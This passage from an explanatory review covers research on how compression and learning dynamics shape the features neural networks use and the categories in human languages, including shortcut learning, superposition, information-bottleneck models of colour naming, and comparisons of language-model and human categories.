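In the colour test, three quarters of the images came from one environment, which made colour a fairly good shortcut. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, and those trained on more data used shape instead. This shift away from shortcuts is the usual argument for collecting more data.

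In the watermark test, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. Marty and colleagues also reversed 15% of the labels and coloured the digits to match the reversed labels, which made shape less reliable than colour and watermark together. Networks with a moderate amount of data used shape, but those with much more data used the watermarks instead, which would not help in a new environment with unfamiliar patterns. Limiting the data would therefore have kept the networks using shape, the feature a person would use.

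In both tests, the networks switched features at about the dataset size where the two description lengths crossed, although they switched gradually and the theory predicts an abrupt change. Marty and colleagues then varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks, and compared the predicted switching points with the observed ones. The two were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976. A less reliable colour code made networks switch to shape sooner, and a larger set of watermarks made them keep using shape for longer.

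This is some of the best evidence that compression pressure selects abstractions, because the theory predicted both the direction and the timing of the change. But it comes from one semi-synthetic task and small networks with two hidden layers. Measuring the model cost requires training a new network at many dataset sizes, which takes a lot of compute. Each candidate model also used a separate set of features, whereas real features overlap and a network can combine them.

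The measure of simplicity is a more serious limitation. The theory counts a feature as simple for a network if that network learns it from few examples. So it uses how fast a network learns each feature alone to predict which one the network will use when they compete. This prediction could have failed, since the features could have interfered with each other in some other way. But the theory can't predict which features will be simple for a new kind of network. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, because the network has already absorbed much of the structure they depend on. If so, a feature that is complex for an untrained network could be simple for a pretrained one.

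### Learning speed and the choice of optimiser

Gradient descent might favour features that are quick to learn even if it doesn't minimise description length. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a task where the label depends on whether two yes/no inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone. A third input is a shortcut that agrees with the label in all but a small share of cases.

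They proved that a network with one hidden layer learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, those examples have little further effect on its weights, and learning slows before it has found the real rule. If the exceptions are rare enough, the network ends up right on nearly every example that fits the shortcut and wrong on nearly every exception. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to have learned the real rule had the shortcut been absent.

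Rarer exceptions also make N\* larger, because the shortcut wastes fewer bits. The two accounts therefore often predict the same winner, and the coloured-digit experiment doesn't clearly separate them. They may differ about what happens later. In Marty and colleagues' theory, the learner drops the shortcut once a better model saves more bits in encoding the data than it adds to the model's description. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept the exceptions at a fixed share of the data, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learned the real rule but kept the shortcut in a separate group of units.

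The optimiser can also change which feature a network relies on. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position revealed the digit. They trained the same type of network on these images with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Muon, then tested both networks on images where the pixel and the digit disagreed. By the end of training, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often.

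Dragutinović and colleagues explain this with a result about simplified networks. In these networks, gradient descent learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same rate. A faint pixel is a weak feature, even though "look at this pixel" is a very short rule. When they made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage, and Muon reached the higher peak accuracy on images with no added pixel. So how simple a feature was for SGD depended partly on how strongly it stood out in the data.

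In another of their experiments, the optimiser determined whether a network learned a shared abstraction. The network received the numbers 1 to 4 from seven sources, each with its own code, and had to send the same answer for each number to any of seven outputs. It trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and output, and fitted them perfectly with either optimiser. With SGD, which is biased towards simple solutions, it learned one shared representation with about four independent directions and also solved the other 35 pairings. With simplified Muon, which lacks that bias, it memorised the 14 pairings and did badly on the rest.

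Learning features at a more equal rate isn't always enough to overcome a shortcut. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with digits and photographs and found that a network trained with Muon still ignored the photographs. Yunis then trained a series of networks, blocking each one from using the directions most prominent in the weights of the earlier ones. The first networks relied on the digits, but later ones relied increasingly on the photographs. Exchanging cars for trucks made these later networks wrong more than 60% of the time. Their accuracy on ordinary new images also fell, since they were using the harder feature. On larger image networks, the method was hardly better than combining networks trained from different random starts.

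### When the network needs every feature

In all these experiments, a network could ignore one feature and still do well. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed this option by making networks report each feature through a separate output. In the basic version, the input was 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new inputs.

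Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer they could predict from each feature. For example, suppose the easy feature moves one unit between −3 and 3, and the hard feature moves another between −1 and 1. Each unit reveals its feature with certainty, but the easy feature accounts for 9/10 of the variance.

The easy feature took up much more of the variance than the hard one, although the task needed both equally. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the remaining gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature from its inputs in several ways. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs toward its share of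 the variance, the gap disappeared.

Features present in 10% of the examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. In transformers, features that the network had to report earlier in its output tended to account for more variance.

These biases don't always favour the simple feature. In some image networks, colour, the easiest feature to learn, accounted for the most variance. In ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, shape accounted for the most, even though these networks also learned colour first. Adding more objects to the picture and reducing the number of possible labels removed the preference for shape. When Lampinen and colleagues trained simple networks with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the networks became slightly biased towards the hard feature.

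Researchers who infer a network's concepts from its activations can miss some of them. A common method, principal component analysis, keeps only the few directions in which activity varies most. In one network, Lampinen and colleagues could recover the easy feature perfectly from the top two directions, but they needed at least four to recover the hard feature better than chance. A researcher who plotted only the top two would see two clusters and could conclude that the network had only one concept.

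Sparse autoencoders could have a similar problem. Researchers train these networks to reconstruct another network's activations by combining a few features from a long list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a feature with little variance contributes little to the score. Comparisons between networks can also mislead. On a standard measure of similarity, two networks that both computed hard features scored as less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones.

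A low-variance feature can still be important. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted a layer's activity along one feature's direction, they reversed the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature needed only a small shift. Conversely, a network can carry information that it doesn't use. Yunis trained a simple classifier on the middle layers of early networks that had answered from the digits alone, and it correctly distinguished cars from trucks 65% of the time. Yunis cautions that the classifier was large enough to have learned some of the distinction itself. So to find out which feature a network's answers depend on, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the answers change.

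The same preference for simple features appears in a network trained on ordinary photographs. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet trained on ImageNet and scored a feature as complex if a simple classifier could detect it only in the late layers. Sky, grass and lines were among the simple features, and whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. Complex features appeared later in training and tended to matter less to the network's decisions. As training went on, the most important features became detectable in earlier layers, which suggests that training shortened the computation of the features the network used most. The extraction method worked by reconstructing activations, so it may have missed some complex features that account for little of their variance.

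### More features than dimensions

A layer with limited width may not have room to give every feature its own direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what happens then. Their toy model squeezes n features into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here x is the list of feature values, W is a matrix with one column for each feature, and b is a list of adjustable constants. A feature's column is the direction that represents it. Training minimises

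L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is usually zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose one feature is how much a text is about cricket and the other is how much of it is in Latin. The model can store cricket as a positive number and Latin as a negative one. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the model recovers either feature perfectly if the other is absent. But if cricket is 0.8 and Latin is 0.3, the stored number is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the model recovers 0.5 for cricket and 0 for Latin. Alternatively, the model can store only cricket and always output the average for Latin.

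Let p be the probability that a feature is present, and let both features have an importance of 1. With weights of 1 and −1 and b = 0, storing both features gives an average loss of p²/3, because errors occur only when both are present. Dropping one feature gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4.

| Probability that each feature is present | Loss from storing both | Loss from dropping one |
|---|---|---|
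| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.031 |

Storing both features is far better than dropping one when they are rare, but worse when both are always present. At p = 0.1, Latin is worth storing if it is at least about 6% as important as cricket.

Elhage and colleagues call the shared arrangement superposition. They trained a model to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the model gave the two most important ones a direction each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

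Because of superposition, a tight limit on width doesn't have to produce broad categories. Cricket and Latin share a dimension in the model because they rarely occur together, but later layers can still tell them apart, so the model hasn't merged them into one concept. Superposition can also make a single unit in a real network respond to several unrelated things, so someone who treats each unit as a concept could infer strange abstractions that the network doesn't have.

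Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained much larger versions of the model, with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were present at a time on average. They found that the loss falls in inverse proportion to the width only above a critical width. Below it, the model represents some features well and almost completely drops the rest, though it always represents more features than it has dimensions. They report that studies from 2025 had found the same inverse relationship, but had treated every feature as represented.

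The critical width grows roughly as k log(n/k), where k is the average number of features present and n is the total. With 50 of 10,000 features present, this is about 265 times an unspecified constant. With 100 present, it is about 460 times the same constant. A layer therefore needs far fewer dimensions than features, as long as few features occur together.

The narrow models also show a limit to what compression can explain. When all the features were equally common and equally important, the models still kept some and dropped others. Width determined how many features they kept, but not which. Since nothing in the data distinguished the features, the choice presumably depended on the random starting weights. When some features were more common than others, the models tended to keep the common ones. A narrow network may therefore drop a distinction that rarely comes up in training, even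 if people consider it vital, unless the training objective gives it extra weight.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Their toy model is also given separate features to reproduce. It can help explain which of those features a network stores, but a network that learns from photographs or text has to form its own features.

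## Studies of human languages: are everyday categories efficient codes?

People also have to form their own categories, and their vocabularies show which ones they settled on. English has separate everyday words for green and blue, while many other languages use one word for both. But as far as linguists know, every language distinguishes black from white. If compression shapes human concepts, it should help explain both this variation and its limits.

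Tishby and Zaslavsky, who proposed the information plane, developed a theory with Charles Kemp and Terry Regier, who study how languages divide the world into categories. The four argue that languages compress what people perceive into words about as efficiently as possible.

### The colour-naming model

*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) treats colour naming as a game. A speaker sees a colour and says a word, and a listener tries to work out the colour from the word.

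The speaker is slightly uncertain about the colour. The model represents the percept of a colour c as a probability distribution over colours y,

m(y) ∝ exp(−‖y − c‖² / 2σ²),

which is a bell curve with its peak at c. The distances come from CIELAB, a colour space that approximates human vision. The model sets σ to 8 units, a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart. A colour 8 units from c therefore gets 61% as much probability as c itself, and a colour 24 units away gets about 1%.

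The speaker then chooses a word w with probability q(w|m). These probabilities make up the language's naming system, and researchers can estimate them by counting how many speakers use each word for each colour.

The listener hears only the word and averages all the percepts that could have prompted it, giving more weight to the more likely ones. If speakers use one word equally often for one shade of green and one shade of blue, the listener's reconstruction puts half its probability near each. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the speaker's percept and the listener's reconstruction measures the information lost.

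The model also needs an estimate of how often people talk about each colour, which linguists call communicative need. This is hard to measure directly, so Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred it from each language's naming data, using a method that assumes as little else as possible, and averaged the results across languages.

The model scores a naming system with the information bottleneck (IB) trade-off, F = I(M;W) − βI(W;U), where the percept M is the input, the word W is the code and the colour U is the relevance variable. As with the animals, a distinction is worth making only if β is above 1 and each bit it adds to the code gives at least 1/β bits about the colour.

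A language's deviation from the optimum is

ε = (F − F\*) / β,

where F\* is the lowest possible score at that β, and β is whichever value makes ε smallest. If the language and the optimal system have the same complexity, I(M;W), then ε is the number of bits about the colour that the language fails to convey.

### How close languages come to the limit

For the World Color Survey, researchers asked speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies to name 330 coloured chips. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated communicative need from four fifths of their languages, tested the model on the rest, and repeated this until every language had been tested. On average, a language conveyed 0.18 bits less about the colour than the best system of the same complexity. When they measured complexity by the number of common colour words, as an earlier theory did, the shortfall was 0.70 bits. Colour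 vocabularies are therefore much closer to the best possible codes when complexity is measured in bits than when it is measured by the number of categories.

Zaslavsky and colleagues also compared each language with the optimal system at its best-fitting β. On a scale where lower scores mean more similar categories, the average was 0.18, against 0.47 for the earlier theory. One number per language therefore accounts for much of the variation in colour naming, including how many categories there are. That number varies little between languages. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, place them all between β = 1 and β = 1.14. Even at the top of this range, a distinction has to give about 0.88 bits of information about the colour for each bit of complexity it adds.

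As β rises, the optimal colour categories split one after another, like the berry categories. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) report in *Information-Theoretic efficiency and semantic variation* that this sequence captures key ideas from Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's 1969 theory of how languages gain colour words. The optimal systems also have soft boundaries and leave large regions of colour space without a consistent name, as real languages do.

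A stricter test is whether moving a language's category boundaries makes it less efficient. The survey's chips form a grid with hue along one side, so researchers can rotate all of a language's categories around the hue circle by the same amount. This moves the boundaries to different hues but keeps the number of categories and their layout. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, compared each language with 39 rotated versions of itself, and 93% of the languages were more efficient than all 39. The comparison probably favours the real languages somewhat, because the estimate of communicative need came from how people name colours.

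Some evidence also comes from change over time. *The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* (2021) finds that colour naming in Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, changed over four decades while remaining close to optimal.

### Containers, animals and pronouns

Colour is unusually convenient to study because it already has a standard perceptual space. Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, had to construct one for household containers. They used data from 65 Dutch speakers who had sorted 192 pictures of containers, such as bottles, boxes and tubes, into piles. The more often people put two containers in the same pile, the more similar the two were in the model.

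Dutch and French speakers had also named the containers. The deviation from the optimum was 0.16 for Dutch and 0.18 for French. Zaslavsky and colleagues made 10,000 artificial systems for each language by shuffling which containers got which names. These had average deviations of about 0.3, and every one was less efficient than the real language. The result was similar when they assumed that people need to talk about all the containers equally often, so it doesn't depend on inferring need from the names. But Dutch and French are closely related, and this test is easier to pass than the one that rotated colours, because shuffling breaks up any sensible category.

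For animals, Zaslavsky and colleagues used 757 features, such as "is big" and "is edible", that Dutch speakers had listed for 113 kinds of animal, and they used familiarity to measure need. They compared the optimal systems with a survey of 144 languages by Cecil Brown, who found that languages tend to gain words for fish, birds and snakes before general words for mammals and for "wugs" (worms and small insects). The first optimal split separated fish from everything else, but wugs came next, before birds separated from mammals, and snakes never got a category. The researchers suggest that features listed by Dutch people may not suit other societies. That is plausible, and it means the order in which an efficient code adds categories depends on whose features go into the model.

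Later studies applied the same framework to pronouns and to grammatical markers of number, tense and evidentiality (how the speaker knows something). *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression* (Imel, Culbertson and colleagues, 2025) cites these studies among the evidence that the framework holds across hundreds of languages.

### Which categories people find easy to learn

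Vocabularies develop over many generations, so their efficiency might come from the way people use language and reveal little about how individuals form concepts. Laboratory experiments test individuals by teaching them new categories. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that a category's difficulty depends on the length of the shortest logical formula for it, counting each mention of a feature. Three ways of picking out four of the eight animals from earlier show how this works:

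| Category | Shortest formula with "and", "or" and "not" | Boolean complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous animals | Dangerous | 1 |
| Dangerous and edible, or neither | (dangerous and edible) or (not dangerous and not edible) | 4 |
| Animals with an odd number of the three traits | Each trait has to appear several times | 10 |

*The logic of human learning* (Chater, 2000) describes an experiment in which people saw pictures of "amoebas" with yes/no features, such as the shape and size of their nuclei, and had to learn which ones belonged to a species. Across a wide range of categories, those with longer formulas were harder to learn. *Categorization Under Complexity* (Fass and Feldman, 2002) found that description length also accounted well for how people learn categories in two dimensions.

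Each of the three categories gives 1 bit of information about the animal, so they differ only in the length of their rules, which depends on the description language. If "an odd number of" were a basic term alongside "and" and "or", the last category's rule would need only three mentions instead of ten. So Feldman's result is evidence about which description language human learners use, as well as evidence that they prefer short descriptions.

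Imel and Zaslavsky (2024), in *Optimal compression in human concept learning*, take a different approach, based on rate-distortion theory. Their learner compresses each training example x into a concept c while keeping down the penalty

d(x,c) = α × (error in predicting the label) + (1 − α) × ‖x − x̂‖²,

where x̂ is the average of the examples in the concept, so that the second term measures how far x is from a typical member. When α = 1, only labels count and the model reduces to the IB. It then has trouble with new examples, because nothing in the code reflects which examples resemble each other. The settings that best matched people were in between, with some attention to labels and some to features.

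Imel and Zaslavsky compared their model with data from three classic experiments. In one, people sorted drawings of rockets that varied in four yes/no features, and the model explained 93% of the variation in their answers. In another, people sorted ellipses by brightness and shape, and it explained 82%. Older models explain over 99% of the variation in the ellipse data, but the new model has only two adjustable parameters and does better on a standard score that penalises extra ones. They also tried three assumptions about how people apply a learned concept. The best one differed between the two experiments, so choosing among them gives the model a little more flexibility than the two parameters alone.

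The third experiment used six types of category, including the three in the table. Imel and Zaslavsky simulated learning by gradually raising β, and the model's errors mostly followed the human order of difficulty. The exception was the "both or neither" type, which people, but not the model, learn more easily than three other types. Only adults sorting objects by easily separated features, such as size, shape and shading, show this advantage. The difficulty of a logical rule can therefore depend on how a learner perceives the features.

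Accounts other than compression also fit such data. Some researchers explain a category's difficulty by how often an object stays in the category when one feature changes. But MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, report that their information-theoretic model matches or beats several standard models on other classic experiments.

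### Is convexity a better explanation?

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors holds that natural concepts are convex regions of a conceptual space, so if two shades are both red, every shade between them should be red too. Colour categories are mostly convex, so perhaps convexity is the property that matters and efficiency merely follows from it.

In their 2026 paper, Imel and Zaslavsky proved that neither efficiency nor convexity entails the other. Their example of an efficient system that isn't convex is telling a friend whether to walk straight (forward or back) or to turn (left or right). "Straight" covers two opposite directions and nothing in between, but it is a good category if only that distinction matters. They also generated 971,525 perfectly convex colour systems, many of which were far from the efficiency limit and looked nothing like those of human languages. Because they deliberately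 searched for systems that convey little, this result shows that convex systems can be inefficient, but not how often they are.

The comparison with rotated languages is more informative. Only 13% of languages were more convex than all their rotated versions, while 93% were more efficient than all of them. Once efficiency was taken into account, convexity was of almost no further help in distinguishing real systems from rotated ones.

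In *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*, Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) took real and optimal colour systems and shuffled the names of some of the colours. They did not use rotations, because moving categories along the grid distorts them in CIELAB. Systems closer to the optimum tended to be more convex, but the correlation was only 0.30.

They then built small artificial worlds to find out what the correlation depends on. With 11 meanings in a row and equal need for each, the correlation was 0.93. When nearly all the need was for the two meanings at the ends, it fell to 0.29. In another world, the two ends were the most needed meanings and amounted to the same thing, like forward and back. The correlation there was −0.95, because an efficient code puts both ends in one category, which violates convexity.

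The two papers use different measures and comparisons, but their results are fairly compatible. Efficient codes are convex in some environments but not others, depending heavily on the distribution of needs. Efficiency can therefore explain why colour categories are mostly convex, but convexity can't explain where their boundaries fall.

### Many efficient systems are unlike human ones

A more serious difficulty for the compression account is that efficient systems are easy to produce. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, placed between 3 and 10 category centres at random in colour space and made each word less likely for colours further from its centre. All 800 resulting systems came close to the efficiency limit, and they tended to be more efficient than real languages. Yet 38% were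 unlike any language in the World Color Survey. So even when the measure of efficiency includes human colour perception and human needs, being efficient rules out many systems but isn't enough to single out the human ones.

Carlsson and colleagues think the rest of the explanation lies in how people pass languages on. They simulated this with pairs of small neural networks, a speaker and a listener:

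1. A new speaker learns colour names from examples that the previous speaker produced, and a new listener learns from the new speaker.
2. The two play a game in which the listener guesses the colour from the word. Both get a higher reward the closer the guess is in CIELAB, and both adjust their weights.
3. The speaker names 300 colours, which become the examples for the next generation.

After up to 250 generations, the systems were efficient and resembled human languages more than the random ones did. When the first generation started with one of the efficient but unfamiliar systems, the average dissimilarity to the nearest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, while efficiency improved slightly. Learning without the game produced systems that were often too simple, and about 6% ended up with a single word for everything. The game without repeated learning produced systems more complex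 than any in the survey.

The simulation also matched real languages better than the IB did for systems with three colour terms, the one case where optimal systems look clearly different from real ones. Most of the simulated three-term systems resembled real languages, and a minority resembled the optimum. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the human solution is slightly worse than the optimum but easier for cultural evolution to reach.

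A language's history can restrict it in a similar way. When a language gains a colour term, its existing terms bias which efficient system it moves to. Vocabularies that grow one term at a time therefore reach fewer of the efficient systems than vocabularies of the same size built from scratch. Two languages with the same needs and the same number of terms could end up with different categories because they started from different ones.

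Human experiments complicate the claim that learning alone is too weak to make word systems efficient. Imel, Culbertson and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which chains of people learned made-up words, each person from the previous person's answers, without communicating. One experiment used words for colours, and the other used words for circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line, for which people had no ready-made categories. In both experiments, the systems became more efficient over the generations. All but two chains in each experiment ended with a system more efficient than all 1,000 shuffled versions of it. Imel and colleagues suggest that people may already have some preference for informative words, or that the result may be an artefact of the design. For the circles, they also chose how much weight the model gives to angle based on the chains, but this weight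 was the same in every generation, so it can't by itself explain the improvement.

Chaabouni and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a compression pressure affects the categories networks learn. Their two networks had 1,024 words for 330 colours, more than enough to give each colour its own name. One network named a colour, and the other had to pick it out from a pair. The networks still developed naming systems about as simple and efficient as human ones, although they made some mistakes. On the hardest version of the game, the best pair of networks used 2.5 bits and succeeded 95% of the time, while the simplest error-free system the researchers constructed needed 5.4 bits.

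When the networks played the same game with increasingly continuous signals instead of separate words, their naming systems became more complex and eventually stopped being efficient. Having to use discrete words therefore caused much of the compression, but it did not fully determine the categories, which differed from human ones in some respects.

### Learners with other senses and other needs

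All these colour models rely heavily on data and assumptions about people. CIELAB describes how colours look to humans, the estimates of need come from human naming, and the choice of relevance variable assumes that colour words exist to let a listener recover what the speaker saw. Even the networks received colours as CIELAB coordinates. The studies are therefore good evidence that human languages are efficient codes given human senses and needs, but not that any efficient learner would form the same categories. The model predicts that many would not.

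If two colours produce the same percept, the best code gives them the same mix of words at every β. A learner that can't tell red from green would therefore never name them differently, however much accuracy matters. Two flowers that look identical to us might get different names from a learner that sees ultraviolet, if telling them apart were useful enough.

Changing the needs can have just as large an effect. Imel and Zaslavsky proved in 2026 that, for a simple circular range of stimuli, every convex system conveys no information in some environment where another convex system with the same number of categories conveys as much as that number allows. Suppose a machine sorts ripe tomatoes that come in eight equally common shades, all of which English speakers call red. The English colour words would convey 0 bits about the shade, while eight words, one for each shade, would convey 3 bits.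 People also adapt their words to their needs. Imel and Zaslavsky cite evidence that languages in cold regions are less likely to use one word for both snow and ice.

Which categories are best also depends on what they are used for. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* derives colour categories from photographs, with the kind of object as the relevance variable. The best categories are therefore those that most help to identify an object from its average colour, for example as an apple or a banana. The resulting categories partly matched those in human languages.

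We should therefore expect an artificial learner's categories to resemble ours more closely the more it shares our inputs, needs and purposes, though even then more than one set of categories could be efficient. This prediction is hard to make precise outside colour, because Zaslavsky and colleagues had no standard perceptual space even for bottles and boxes, and there is none for harm or honesty. Language models are a special case because they learn from text that already uses human categories. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) repeats some of these colour studies with language models.

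## Direct comparisons of human and language-model categories

Two papers at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 used compression theory to compare language models with people, and they seem to disagree. Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025) concluded in *From Tokens to Thoughts* that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do and lose some of the concepts' meaning. Imel and Zaslavsky concluded in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* that efficient compression shapes categories in both models and people.

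### Everyday nouns

Shani and colleagues took their human categories from three psychology experiments of the 1970s, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. The experiments cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture. They also record how typical of its category people found each item. For example, an orange is a typical fruit, but a squash isn't.

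Shani and colleagues extracted embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network, from more than 40 models. They took both the input embedding, which is the same wherever a word occurs, and the embeddings that later layers produced when the model read a short sentence such as "This is a robin." They then used the k-means algorithm to sort the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories.

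Adjusted mutual information measures how closely the clusters match the human categories, and is about 0 for random groupings and 1 for identical ones. It was about 0.55 at each model's best layer. The input embeddings matched the human categories much less closely, with listed scores between 0.16 and 0.27 for BERT-large, an early model with 340 million weights, and below 0.05 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights.

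Larger models didn't match the English categories better. BERT and similar models, which learn from the words on both sides of a gap, did as well as much larger models that predict the next word. So did Word2Vec and GloVe, older systems that give each word a single fixed embedding. A model may therefore be able to learn broad categories such as birds and furniture just from which words tend to occur together.

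The models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues tested whether the items people found most typical were also the closest to their category in the embeddings. The rank correlations were mostly below 0.2, even at the best layers, whereas Word2Vec's were between 0.35 and 0.44. A model can therefore put robins and penguins in the same cluster without placing robins nearer the cluster's centre. But this test assumes that models represent typicality as closeness, and a model might still give human-like ratings if asked how typical a penguin is.

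### The efficiency score

To compare efficiency, Shani and colleagues gave each grouping a score,

L = I(X;C) + β × D,

where X is an item, C is its category and lower is better. D is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the mean embedding of its category. They set β to 1. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories in all three datasets and for most numbers of clusters. Shani and colleagues suggest that human categories also have to support communication and causal reasoning, which this score doesn't reward.

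The psychology experiments recorded which category each item belongs to and how typical it is, but not its position in a space. Shani and colleagues needed positions to calculate D for the human categories, and their formula takes these from embeddings. They almost certainly used the model's own embeddings, although they never say so outright. This is a serious problem because k-means is designed to minimise D, so for a given number of clusters, the human categories could hardly have a lower D than the k-means clusters.

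Suppose a model represents each of five animals by one number: robin 0, sparrow 1, penguin 5, trout 6 and salmon 7. The scores are:

| Grouping | I(X;C) | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: robin, sparrow and penguin; trout and salmon | 0.97 | 2.90 | 3.87 |
| k-means: robin and sparrow; penguin, trout and salmon | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.47 |

The k-means grouping scores better than the human categories because this model places penguins next to fish, whether or not they belong there. K-means would very probably still score better if random numbers replaced the embeddings.

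Human categories could still score lower on the first term, which k-means doesn't minimise. Categories of uneven size give fewer bits about the item, so a sufficiently uneven set could have a lower total. Shani and colleagues also report that human categories have higher average entropy than the clusters. That measure depends on how much the embeddings within a group vary, so it probably favours k-means too.

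The efficiency result therefore shows that human categories only partly match the clusters in the models' embeddings, which the moderate agreement scores had already shown. It can't show that models compress more aggressively than people. The weak correlations with typicality don't have this problem, because they don't depend on the k-means clusters having a low D.

A more informative comparison would score both groupings in a space based on people's judgements of similarity, like the one Zaslavsky and colleagues built for bottles and boxes. Human categories might well be more efficient in that space. Even by Shani and colleagues' own score, greater efficiency didn't go with more human-like categories. Input embeddings scored as more efficient than those from later layers, but matched human categories less closely.

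### Naming colours

Imel and Zaslavsky measured efficiency with the colour-naming model that Zaslavsky and colleagues had applied to human languages. They first asked 39 language models to name the 330 colours of the World Color Survey, choosing from 14 English terms. Each prompt gave the colour's red, green and blue values, and some models also received an image of it.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and the largest Gemma 3 model named colours much as English speakers do, while many of the other models used simpler systems. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally did better, but Llama 3.3 did poorly despite having 70 billion parameters. A few models produced categories closer to those of other languages in the survey, such as Mayoruna, than to those of English.

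A model could do well on this test by repeating how English text uses colour words. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore repeated the 2013 experiment on chains of learners and made-up colour words that Imel, Culbertson and colleagues had reanalysed. With language models, the procedure was:

1. Pair colours at random with nonsense words such as "Tovo" and "Feglu", giving six examples for each word. The prompt calls the colour values "features" and never mentions colour.
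2. Have the model choose one of the words for each of the 330 colours. It sees the examples and up to ten of its most recent answers.
3. Use a random sample of its answers as the examples for the next generation, and repeat this for up to 13 generations.

The experiment used Gemini 2.0 Flash and large versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. In all four, the random systems moved close to the efficiency limit within about four generations, much as the human chains had. But only Gemini's systems covered the same range of complexity as human languages. The other three models ended up with systems at the low end of that range.

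Getting close to the limit is weak evidence of human-like categories, because a system can do it just by simplifying its vocabulary. A vocabulary with one word for everything is exactly on the limit, since it uses 0 bits and conveys 0 bits. Of 20 chains that Imel and Zaslavsky ran with smaller models, 19 ended with a one-word vocabulary.

The evidence for Gemini is stronger. Rotating its final categories around the hue circle made them less efficient and less like those of human languages, while the results were less conclusive for the other three models. In the hardest version, with 14 words, Gemini also did better than a simple program that gave each colour the label of the most similar example. The other models did worse than this program at matching human languages.

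Imel and Zaslavsky argue that Gemini has a human-like bias towards efficient categories and isn't merely imitating its training data. The nonsense words do prevent it from copying English colour terms. But web text contains many red, green and blue values next to colour names, so a model trained on it may identify the "features" as colours and use what it learned about them in training.

Two of their other results suggest that familiarity matters. The best models all named colours much less like English speakers when given CIELAB coordinates, even though CIELAB is closer to human vision. Gemini also had trouble with circles described by two numbers, radius and angle, although it developed increasingly compact categories when given pictures of them. Imel and Zaslavsky think online text probably gave Gemini no way to connect those numbers with what the circles look like.

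Imel and Zaslavsky also tested OLMo 2 32B at several points in its training. Its agreement with English colour naming rose only slightly during training on up to 6 trillion tokens of general text, then jumped within 1,000 steps of a second stage, whose data included examples of following instructions. The model may have learned the colour categories in the first stage but learned to use them in answers only in the second. They leave open whether the bias towards efficiency comes from the data, the size of the model or this later training.

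Giving models a fixed list of colour terms can hide differences in their vocabularies. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) let six models name 957 colours freely, asking about each colour 100 times. The models could process both images and text and had 7 to 9 billion weights. Twenty-one shared terms, including green, blue and purple, made up 67.7% of the answers. Some models used few other terms. GLM4.1V, for instance, called many different shades simply "blue". Other models often added words such as "light" and "dark".

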